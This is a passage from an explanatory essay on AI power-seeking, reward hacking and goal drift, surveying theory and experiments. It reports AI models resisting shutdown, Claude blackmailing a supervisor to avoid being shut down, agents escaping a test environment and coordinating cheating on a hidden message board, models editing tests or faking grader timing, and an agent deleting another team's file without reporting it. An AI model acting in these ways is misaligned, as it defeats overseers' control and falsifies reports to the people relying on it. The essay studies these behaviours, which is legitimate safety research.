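This is a separate claim from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, which describe where one incomplete objective leads if an agent pushes it far enough. The cost-cutter can ruin the backups without acquiring anything or resisting anyone. Equally, an agent with a flawless objective could still have a reason to hang on to its login. Marvin Minsky's old thought experiment combines the two problems: a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole planet into computers. Wanting more computers is the instrumental goal, and everything else on the planet is a left-out attribute. (AI did help to prove the hypothesis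 in November 2026, and the planet is still here.)

### A junction with three exits

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalised part of this idea. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which is always in one of a fixed set of states. Each state has a reward, and the next state depends on the agent's action and sometimes on chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward.

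Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to a single end state, where it stays forever. Right leads to a junction, from which it can pick any of three other end states. Only the end states carry rewards, and the agent maximises only its long-run average reward, so the extra step through the junction doesn't lower that average.

If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best. Three of them are behind the junction, so going right is optimal three times in four, even though the set-up includes no built-in preference for junctions. With n end states behind the junction, going right is optimal n times in n + 1, or about 91% of the time for ten and 99% for ninety-nine.

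Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward the agent can get from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the single end state has a power of 0.5, while the junction has 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. So going right usually earns the agent more reward, and it also gives the agent more power.

Turner and colleagues' theorems don't require rewards to be drawn independently. When the researchers write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting the ways to rearrange rewards among the end states. Any four different rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. The 10 is on the left in six of them and behind the junction in the other 18.

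Such models often represent shutdown as a single state that the system cannot leave. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that policies which maximise average reward tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. Under most ways of scoring the game, including ones very unlike the real score, it is optimal not to run straight into a ghost.

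### What the theorems assume

The results cover optimal policies in finite worlds where the agent can always see which state it is in. Turner and colleagues caution that real tasks are rarely like this and that trained policies are rarely optimal. They conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends some of the results to nearly optimal policies.

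How often going right is optimal also depends on how patient the agent is. If the step through the junction reduced the value of whatever reward the agent found there by a tenth, and rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1, going right would be optimal 67.5% of the time instead of 75%.

Even in the model, the option that gives more power isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example where one road leads towards three end states and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first road gives more power (0.75 against about 0.67), but it is optimal only one time in three, because it is a detour to the other two end states.

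The most disputed assumption is that every reshuffle should count equally, which treats the agent's goal as if it were chosen at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and finds that much less follows from this than Bostrom thought. In a one-off choice between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the options are. An agent choosing whether to take the servers or leave them alone is therefore as likely to take them as not.

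Gallow does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over many outcomes, so it is rarely extreme. A certain outcome is more often the best or worst option.

The second is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered a new prize every day, and the game ends when it takes one. As in the junction example, it will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is unlikely to be better than all the later ones.

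Finally, there is a bias towards keeping the same desires. Suppose the agent will soon choose between a and b, and a change to its desires would make it choose a. If it keeps its current desires, it can choose whichever it prefers. There are three possible outcomes: a with the old desires, b with the old desires, or a with the new ones. If the values it assigns to these outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, keeping the old desires is the better choice two times in three.

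None of these biases is quite a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires will usually prefer to play, because playing leads to more possible futures. A bias towards acts that *might* lead to more choices can therefore lead an agent to accept a serious risk of death.

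Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. An agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and hoard resources on the way to the shop. This objection is strong for short errands but weaker for an agent with a broad goal and months to pursue it, since an hour spent getting a login with more access could help it every day afterwards. Long, open-ended jobs are also the ones firms most want autonomous agents to do.

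The bias towards keeping desires matters most for correction, and Gallow grants that an agent with this bias may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change what it wants. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points to a gap earlier in the argument, where Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

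### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that people infer too much from the claim that power would help with many goals. That claim may be true, but it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue power, and still less that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says that money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without necessarily destroying all their competitors.

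This is a good objection to the argument that AI will cause human extinction by default, but it matters less to the firm. A cost-cutting system that secretly keeps its login after the project ends has already escaped the firm's control, even if it has no goal of taking over the world.

Thorstad also objects to counting end states. In his example, the single shutdown state is replaced by Dreamland, a large set of connected states where the agent can do nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland contains ten states the agent could settle in, and the junction still has three other exits, random rewards favour Dreamland 10 times in 13. So either adding such states is an easy way to make agents switch themselves off, or a sensible agent would see that all ten states are much the same, in which case counting states reveals little about its behaviour.

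The second answer seems right, and it seriously weakens the formal argument. It weakens the informal argument less, because that one doesn't depend on counting. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch the coffee can't do so if somebody has switched it off. Similarly, the cost-cutter can't cut October's bill if it stops running in September. This argument only works if the agent cares about October's bill and doesn't care enough about the firm's right to switch it off.

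*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the theorems don't account for designers' choices, so at most they show that designers need to use some judgement. Thorstad applies the same reasoning to himself. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. A version of him with the opposite preference is mathematically possible, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way.

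Trained systems certainly don't have randomly drawn goals. Developers train models to follow instructions and respect limits, which makes resistance less likely than it would be with random goals. But they also train models to finish long tasks with tools, and access and running time help more with those tasks than with a typical random goal. Nobody can work out which effect is larger by counting reward functions.

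Thorstad offers some evidence for optimism. He gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would consider infecting everybody with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question is only weak evidence of how it will act 500 steps into a task.

### From a wrong objective to resisting correction

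*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) raises the same worry without starting from random goals. It argues that strong optimisation of a misspecified goal will lead general-purpose AI to resist correction, so developers need to limit how far they optimise. Some steps of this argument have much more support than others.

The paper starts with the well-supported claim that a trained model almost never satisfies its training objective exactly. The shortfall is the sum of three errors, which arise because the model can't represent the ideal solution, its data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best available settings. None of these errors can be negative, so the total is zero only if all three are zero. But the shortfall could be very small, so not much follows from this claim on its own.

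Next, Maier and colleagues argue that no written objective fully captures what its designers want. They don't prove this, but few people would dispute it.

On Goodhart's law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that over-optimisation does active harm when large gaps between measure and goal are common enough. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that such results cover only particular families of distributions, and that nobody can measure the relevant gap for a real system. They still consider the harmful case a plausible default, because human preferences are complicated and the gap can grow in many directions. That is a judgement, which someone could reject while accepting every theorem in the paper.

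The last step, from a harmful objective to an agent that resists correction, explicitly assumes instrumental convergence. Gallow and Thorstad contest that assumption, so the paper can't settle the dispute with them.

The paper does suggest a better mechanism than a random draw. Suppose training rewards an agent for each task it finishes, and people interrupt 10 of every 100 tasks. An agent that always stops when asked finishes 90. One that evades the interruptions could finish all 100, so training will favour it unless something penalises the evasion. Whether this happens depends on how often training includes such interruptions and whether the graders notice the evasion, and the paper measures neither.

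### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Experiments can test whether language models resist shutdown when nobody has told them to protect themselves. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes the one he considers most comprehensive, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, the models learned that using the command again would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

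Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced its resistance to 67%, and telling it that the instruction took priority over everything else reduced it to 2%.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the strengthened instructions also explained how to shut down, which was to keep using the command. It also disappeared when the models learned that their operators were shutting them down to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. This second result is hard to reconcile with self-preservation, since a system trying to preserve itself should resist more when it learns it will be wiped. The resistance looks more like confusion about which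 instruction took priority.

Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the trouble came from a single model. The last point is fair for the runs where models were explicitly told to comply, but in the original test three models resisted shutdown nearly every time. Confusion about priorities also doesn't completely rule out an instrumental goal. A model that avoids shutdown so that it can finish its maths is behaving as the thesis predicts, though the tendency is weak enough for a clear instruction to stop it.

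### Blackmail and a message board

In one scenario that Lynch and colleagues tested in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, reports that Lynch and colleagues tested 16 major models and found self-preserving behaviour. The review rates this as weak evidence for self-preservation because the models could preserve their goal only through a harmful act, so they may simply have been solving the puzzle they were given. Some also reasoned about their value to the organisation instead of their own survival. The review adds that the study tested only sudden crises, not slower strategies such as gathering resources.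 Lynch and colleagues, however, think the artificial setting may have led them to underestimate how common the behaviour would be in real use.

An accident during an OpenAI evaluation in 2026 comes closer to testing those. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated it that August. The agents had hacking tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to solve legitimately. More than 1,200 of them set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of the test environment and attacked outside systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview that the agents worked hard to get better internet infrastructure. In their written reasoning, they often described this as a generally useful capability, with no specific plan for how it would help them cheat.

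This is much better evidence for the thesis than the maths test, because nobody designed the scenario to offer the agents a choice between obedience and survival. It is still one incident with no comparison group, and the 1,200 agents were copying ideas from one another, so they aren't 1,200 independent observations. Some of them also gave up their own environments to pass information to the rest. That isn't self-preservation in the usual sense, but it fits a prediction in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that losing any one copy of a system matters less when many are running.

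## Do current AI systems over-optimise?

Language models over-optimise in the laboratory, and researchers have measured it well since 2022. Developers often train a language model on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. That score is a proxy for people's preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how well a language model meets the real goal as its proxy score rises.

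Asking people to rate huge numbers of answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for a small model's score and used the large model's score to check whether the answers had really improved.

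The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. The true score followed this curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). The constant α sets how much the first bit of optimisation helps, and β sets how quickly that benefit shrinks. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 24 million, the entire gain is lost. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully for up to 60,000.

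Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to raise its proxy score, produced a similar rise and fall in the true score. Bigger proxies and more labels gave better true scores. A bigger language model didn't over-optimise more, which is mildly reassuring. The fall can't be purely regressional, because independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would slow the true score's rise but never reverse it.

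### More labels help slowly

Some newer training methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of people's. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

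Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much extra preference data helps. They used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score achievable with each proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as much data raises that score by only 40%. Their theory also implies that developers risk over-optimising if d² grows faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. A plain logarithm fits the measured scores almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but either way collecting more labels doesn't let a developer optimise much further.

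Both of these experiments on reward models used another model as the "truth", but something similar has happened in a product. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI (Rogero, 2026), describes how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained on it mentioned creatures more often, OpenAI used some of their output to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

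### Keeping two quantities steady

The goblins got into ChatGPT through training, but an agent can also go wrong over a long run while its parameters stay fixed. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) looked for this in very simple settings. It tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four text-only tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per model on each task. At every step the model saw the current state, the full history and its rewards, with a separate number for each thing that mattered. The objective left nothing out, and there was no loophole, because the behaviour the researchers wanted also earned the most reward.

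In the harvesting task, the model took potatoes from a stock that regrew faster when more of it remained. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too many and GPT-4o mini too few. In one run, GPT-4o mini had a full stock of 20 and kept cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4, although by the paper's formula it could have taken 5 at every step indefinitely.

Another task was to keep one level close to a target. The level moved up or down a little at random, and the model could add to it but not subtract. The model lost no points for a deviation of up to 10, but lost ten points per unit for a larger one. Both models mostly managed this.

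Both models then had to do the same for two independent levels, A and B, each with a target of 100, and they often failed. In the most extreme published run, GPT-4o mini acted sensibly for seven steps and then began adding too much to B. From step 31 it added 15, then 20, then 25, and the amounts kept rising, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 at a time. B finished 10,978 above its target. Under the paper's formula, the last addition of 325 earned 325 points for consumption and a penalty of about 110,000. The model kept A within about 10 of its target in all the published steps.

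The last task resembles the staff-time example, with logarithmic rewards for two totals, A and B, and a penalty for imbalance between them. The model had 10 units to divide at each step. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with fairly even splits, then gave everything to A from step 11 onwards. On the final step, it gained 0.9 points for the harvest and lost 460 for the imbalance. Giving the 10 units to B would have earned 6.3 points and reduced the imbalance. A hint in the instructions that balance was beneficial improved the results, but failures still occurred.

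This behaviour is striking on tasks that a short program could solve, but it is weak evidence about today's agents. Both models date from 2024. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the published excerpts to illustrate types of failure. They released the raw logs but report no overall failure rates. Some runs went well from start to finish. The instructions also told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have encouraged them to push numbers up.

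Nobody seems to have published a replication on 2026 models. The closest work is *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which turned a classic set of safety puzzles into text and ran them on frontier and mid-scale models. Those puzzles test whether an agent exploits a badly specified objective, not whether it can hold two levels steady for 100 steps.

### Maximising or counting?

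Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the failures resemble "runaway optimisers" and offer several possible explanations, though the paper doesn't test any of them. The models may fall back on maximising whenever they are unsure. They may have learned in training to add up separate rewards, which often makes it best to put all their effort into one. Long, repetitive runs may push the models into unusual internal states. Or the models may be continuing the pattern of their own recent actions.

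The published runs fit the last explanation better than they fit maximising. In the run that ended 10,978 too high, food was unlimited. A model maximising consumption could have requested a million units at step 8 and would have had no reason to keep A under control. Instead, its requests rose by five each time. In another run, GPT-4o mini was over 200 above the target for B and added 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and then 3 units. A maximiser wouldn't have reduced the amounts, and a model correcting towards the target would have stopped adding at once. In a run of the balancing task, the same model split its units between A and B 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, until it reached 0 and 10 and stayed there. B was already ahead when this shift began, so A offered more reward per unit throughout.

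Repetition can also look like runaway growth here because the model can't subtract. The random changes lower each level by about one unit per step on average, so a model that keeps adding 5 will raise the level by about 4 per step, even if it isn't optimising for anything.

Imitation doesn't explain why a series starts, and a few hand-picked runs can't show whether the model is copying itself or maximising. Some fairly simple experiments could. The current state contains everything the model needs, so researchers could delete the history and see whether the runaway stops. They could also insert a false history in which the helpings get smaller. A model that copies itself should continue downwards, while one that maximises should turn back up. Or they could swap the positions of A and B halfway through a run. If the model is pursuing B, its large numbers should move to B's new position, and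 if it is copying, they should stay where they were.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is copying, an engineer could fix much of the problem by shortening the history the agent sees, but if the model has learned to maximise, the engineer would have to change its training.

### Cheating that the model can describe

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated measure in a way its designers did not intend. It is easier to recognise than gradual over-optimisation because the score goes up even though the job plainly hasn't been done.

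METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program run faster. The model wrote code that found the correct answer the grader had already calculated and returned it. The code also disabled the step that made the grader's timing accurate, so the program seemed to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

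How often o3 engaged in reward hacking depended heavily on the task. METR detected it in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks and in roughly 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, including every run on one of those tasks. METR suggests the rate was higher on the research tasks because o3 could read the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder.

On one task, o3 planned to hack in most runs whatever instructions METR gave it. METR ran each version of the instructions 20 times, and o3 planned to hack in 80% of runs with the original wording, 95% when asked to use methods the designer had probably intended, and 70% when told that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease and asked to take no shortcuts. With only 20 runs per version, the differences between these figures mean little.

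### Tests that contradict the instructions

On an ordinary benchmark, somebody has to read the code to find out whether a model cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the automated tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might describe a function that should return 2 for a certain input, while the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model can pass only by cheating.

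When one expected value in the tests had been changed, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks that involved repairing real software with many files and 2.9% of the short programming puzzles. When two tests in the software repairs contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as redefining "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

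Unlike in METR's experiment, the wording of the prompt made a large difference here on the simpler tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the contradictory puzzles when told to implement the function and "pass all tests", but on only 1% when told to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Wording mattered much less for the software repairs, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one.

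Zhong and colleagues found that letting the models end a task by flagging it for a human helped more. GPT-5's cheating rate on those repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the cheating therefore seems to come from models that keep going when they should give up. Allowing repeated attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but it also made the models worse at the ordinary tasks.

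None of these tasks could be done honestly, so these percentages don't measure how often a coding agent cheats in ordinary work. They are more relevant to an agent like the cost-cutter once it has run out of idle machines.

### The 2026 figures

By June 2026, cheating was bad enough to make an important measurement unreliable. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. R&D World reported that OpenAI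 also acknowledged cheating and fabricated research results in Sol's system card, the document that accompanies a model's release.

Other AI systems have behaved similarly to Sol. Rogero cites the coding company Cursor's review of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a software benchmark. An auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working it out. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which draws on access to internal models at four large developers, concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to have finished it.

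It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero reports that Cursor found they generally do, except for OpenAI's models, while ImpossibleBench found the same except for Claude. SpecBench, a test of long coding tasks, found that more capable models cheat less. Models cheat more on harder tasks, and people give the hardest tasks to the best models, so it is difficult to separate the effect of capability from that of task difficulty.

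The latest figures are much lower for some developers. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker whose reward-hacking test runs models through 25 scenarios repeatedly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one failure, which resembles the cost-cutter example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

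OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of this improvement is probably real, since customers hate agents that fake their work, which gives developers a strong reason to fix the problem. But a model can also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, as OpenAI acknowledges. In its report on Sol, METR argued that blatant cheating was in one way reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect misconduct and was willing to report it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A low rate on Gray Swan's scenarios could mean that a model has stopped cheating or that it cheats only where nobody is checking.

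### Does cheating spread?

If learning to cheat in training also taught a model to misbehave in general, that would be far worse than a faked test result. Anthropic tested for this in November 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and they then tested it in quite different situations.

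Rogero reports that learning to hack sharply increased a model's deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research, although the researchers hadn't trained it to do any of these things. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who checked such an agent by talking to it would therefore find nothing wrong.

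It worked better to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but it mostly did not develop the wider misconduct. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to disobey only if the cheating is against instructions. Rogero cautions that nobody understands well why the method works and that later research found gaps in it. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it as one defence among several.

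The experiment shows that misconduct can spread in this way, but not how often it does in ordinary training, because the researchers chose tasks they knew the model could cheat on and told it how. The effect of inoculation also suggests that the cheating itself is less dangerous than what the model learns from it about following instructions.

### Consistent or incoherent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, proposes a way to measure whether a model's errors all push towards the same wrong goal, which a cheating rate does not measure. The researchers run a model on the same task many times and split its error into bias, the part that remains when the runs are averaged, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. They call variance's share of the error "incoherence".

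Suppose the firm's cost-cutter ought to switch off 40 machines. If it switches off 60 in every run, its squared error is 400, all of it bias, and its incoherence is zero. If it switches off 20 in half the runs and 60 in the other half, it averages the correct 40. Its squared error is still 400, but all of it is variance, so its incoherence is 100%. An over-optimiser should look like the agent that always switches off 60.

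Hägele and colleagues found that, across the tasks and frontier models they studied, errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but in several settings they were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

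This seriously challenges the idea of a runaway optimiser, particularly for long runs, where runaway optimisation is supposed to matter most. But incoherence is the share of squared error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the systematic error stays the same. If bias contributes 400 to the squared error and variance grows from 100 to 1,200, incoherence rises from 20% to 75%, but the agent still switches off 20 machines too many on average.

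Reward hacking also looks fairly coherent. On one METR task, o3 hacked in every run. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that trained o3 to believe that users wanted one thing and the grader rewarded another. Versions of o3 taken from later in its training favoured the grader more. Hägele and colleagues argue that their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

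Incoherence also depends on what you measure. The three published runs in which GPT-4o mini overfed B ended 131, 227 and 10,978 above the target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked these runs, so they aren't a sample, but if treated as one, they would have an incoherence of about 64%, even though all three missed in the same direction.

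## Why does behaviour drift during a long run?

A language model's parameters stay fixed while it works, but an agent built on the model can still change its behaviour during a run. Every command and its result add text to the context window, and the model chooses its next action based on everything in the window.

### A fund with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how far an agent strays from its goal as this text builds up. They had language models run a simulated investment fund and gave them a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies the fund owned. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent read prices and news and could buy or sell shares. Some shares suited the assigned goal and others a competing one, such as maximising profit, so the agent's trades showed which goal it was following.

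In one version of the test, the agent spent 30 quarters reading messages that favoured the competing goal, such as emails from unhappy stakeholders and articles about more successful rivals. None contained a direct instruction to change its goal. In another, the agent first had to pursue profit as a step towards cutting emissions, then notice that the fund had reached its target size and return to its real goal. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters after it.

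The score for drift by action is the proportion of available money the agent invests in line with its goal in a baseline run without pressure, minus the proportion it invests that way during the test. If it invests 80% that way in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged each score over 20 runs with different random seeds. In the version with a temporary phase, they also measured drift by inaction, where the agent keeps shares it should have sold. If such shares make up 30% of the final portfolio, compared with 5% in the baseline, that score is 0.25.

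All four models drifted under pressure when the instructions simply stated the goal. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few emphatic sentences that told the agent this was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift in this version. After a temporary phase, the emphatic wording did not prevent drift in most models, and they drifted more by inaction than by action.

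Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Its purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs with a temporary phase, and it kept few of the old shares. Arike and colleagues report that it held its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Al-Refai and colleagues give the figure as 100,000 interactions, which would be a far longer run, since 64 quarters took just over 90,000 tokens. But the result depended on the wording of the instruction. With the plain instruction and profit as the goal, the same model scored above 0.9 for drift.

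### Distance from the instruction

The instruction's distance back in the text does not seem to explain most of the drift. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the temporary phase with a single message of the same length, made up of one repeated token. This kept the instruction just as far back but removed the agent's history of chasing profit. With one exception, the drift scores were much lower than in the original runs, and they rose only slightly as the message got longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites similar evidence from a simulated vending-machine business with runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model broke down in some runs, but the breakdowns were not clearly linked to the context window filling up.

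Long, cluttered contexts seem to weaken some kinds of instruction. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models a file of eight formatting rules near the start of a long debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed data showed this gap between prohibitions and requirements, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length.

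Gamage also added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools to the context. In the two models that were also tested with padding of similar length on a different subject, the content of the descriptions accounted for 62% to 100% of the extra violations. So what fills the context seems to matter more here than how long it is. The rules the models broke were about bullet points and headings, and Gamage acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether a ban on revealing passwords would weaken at the same rate.

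Requirements last longer than prohibitions, possibly because obeying them leaves a visible trace. Each reply that includes the incident number gives the model another example to follow, but a reply without bullet points doesn't show that they are forbidden.

### Copying the past

Language models learn by predicting how a text continues. A text in which an agent has bought profitable, high-emission shares forty times suggests that it will buy them again.

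To test this, Arike and colleagues kept the messages sent to the agent during the temporary phase but replaced everything the agent had written or done with random characters. An agent that copied its history would produce more gibberish and fail to trade. Drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to drift most in this one. But most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. The growing series of numbers in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's tests would also fit this explanation.

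Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They ran the fund simulation on newer models, all of which held the profit goal through 30 quarters of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. They then gave the same models the history of a run in which the much weaker GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten quarters.

Many of the models continued the drift they inherited. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further after taking over. Models that reason in writing before they act did better, but even with reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal without fully returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably. When the inherited history included a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten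 quarters.

A firm would create the same situation if it upgraded the model behind its cost-cutting system halfway through a job and kept the old history. The new model might continue the old one's mistakes even if it passed every test from a clean start. It is hard to judge from the study how often this would happen, because all the models in the pressure test inherited the same run, which the researchers had chosen for its drift.

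A model's past actions can also keep it pursuing an old goal after its instructions change. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude when it reasoned first.

This result is a problem for anyone who plans to correct an agent by editing its instructions. The weight a model gives to its instructions does not fully explain it either. When a user message openly contradicted the assigned goal, Qwen3-235B stuck to its instructions more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, but it was among the worst at recovering from drift.

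### Shares that the agent never sold

In the longest inherited runs, many models spent each quarter's new money correctly but didn't sell the environmental shares they had taken over. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because they had explicitly told the agent to use the whole budget, including money already invested.

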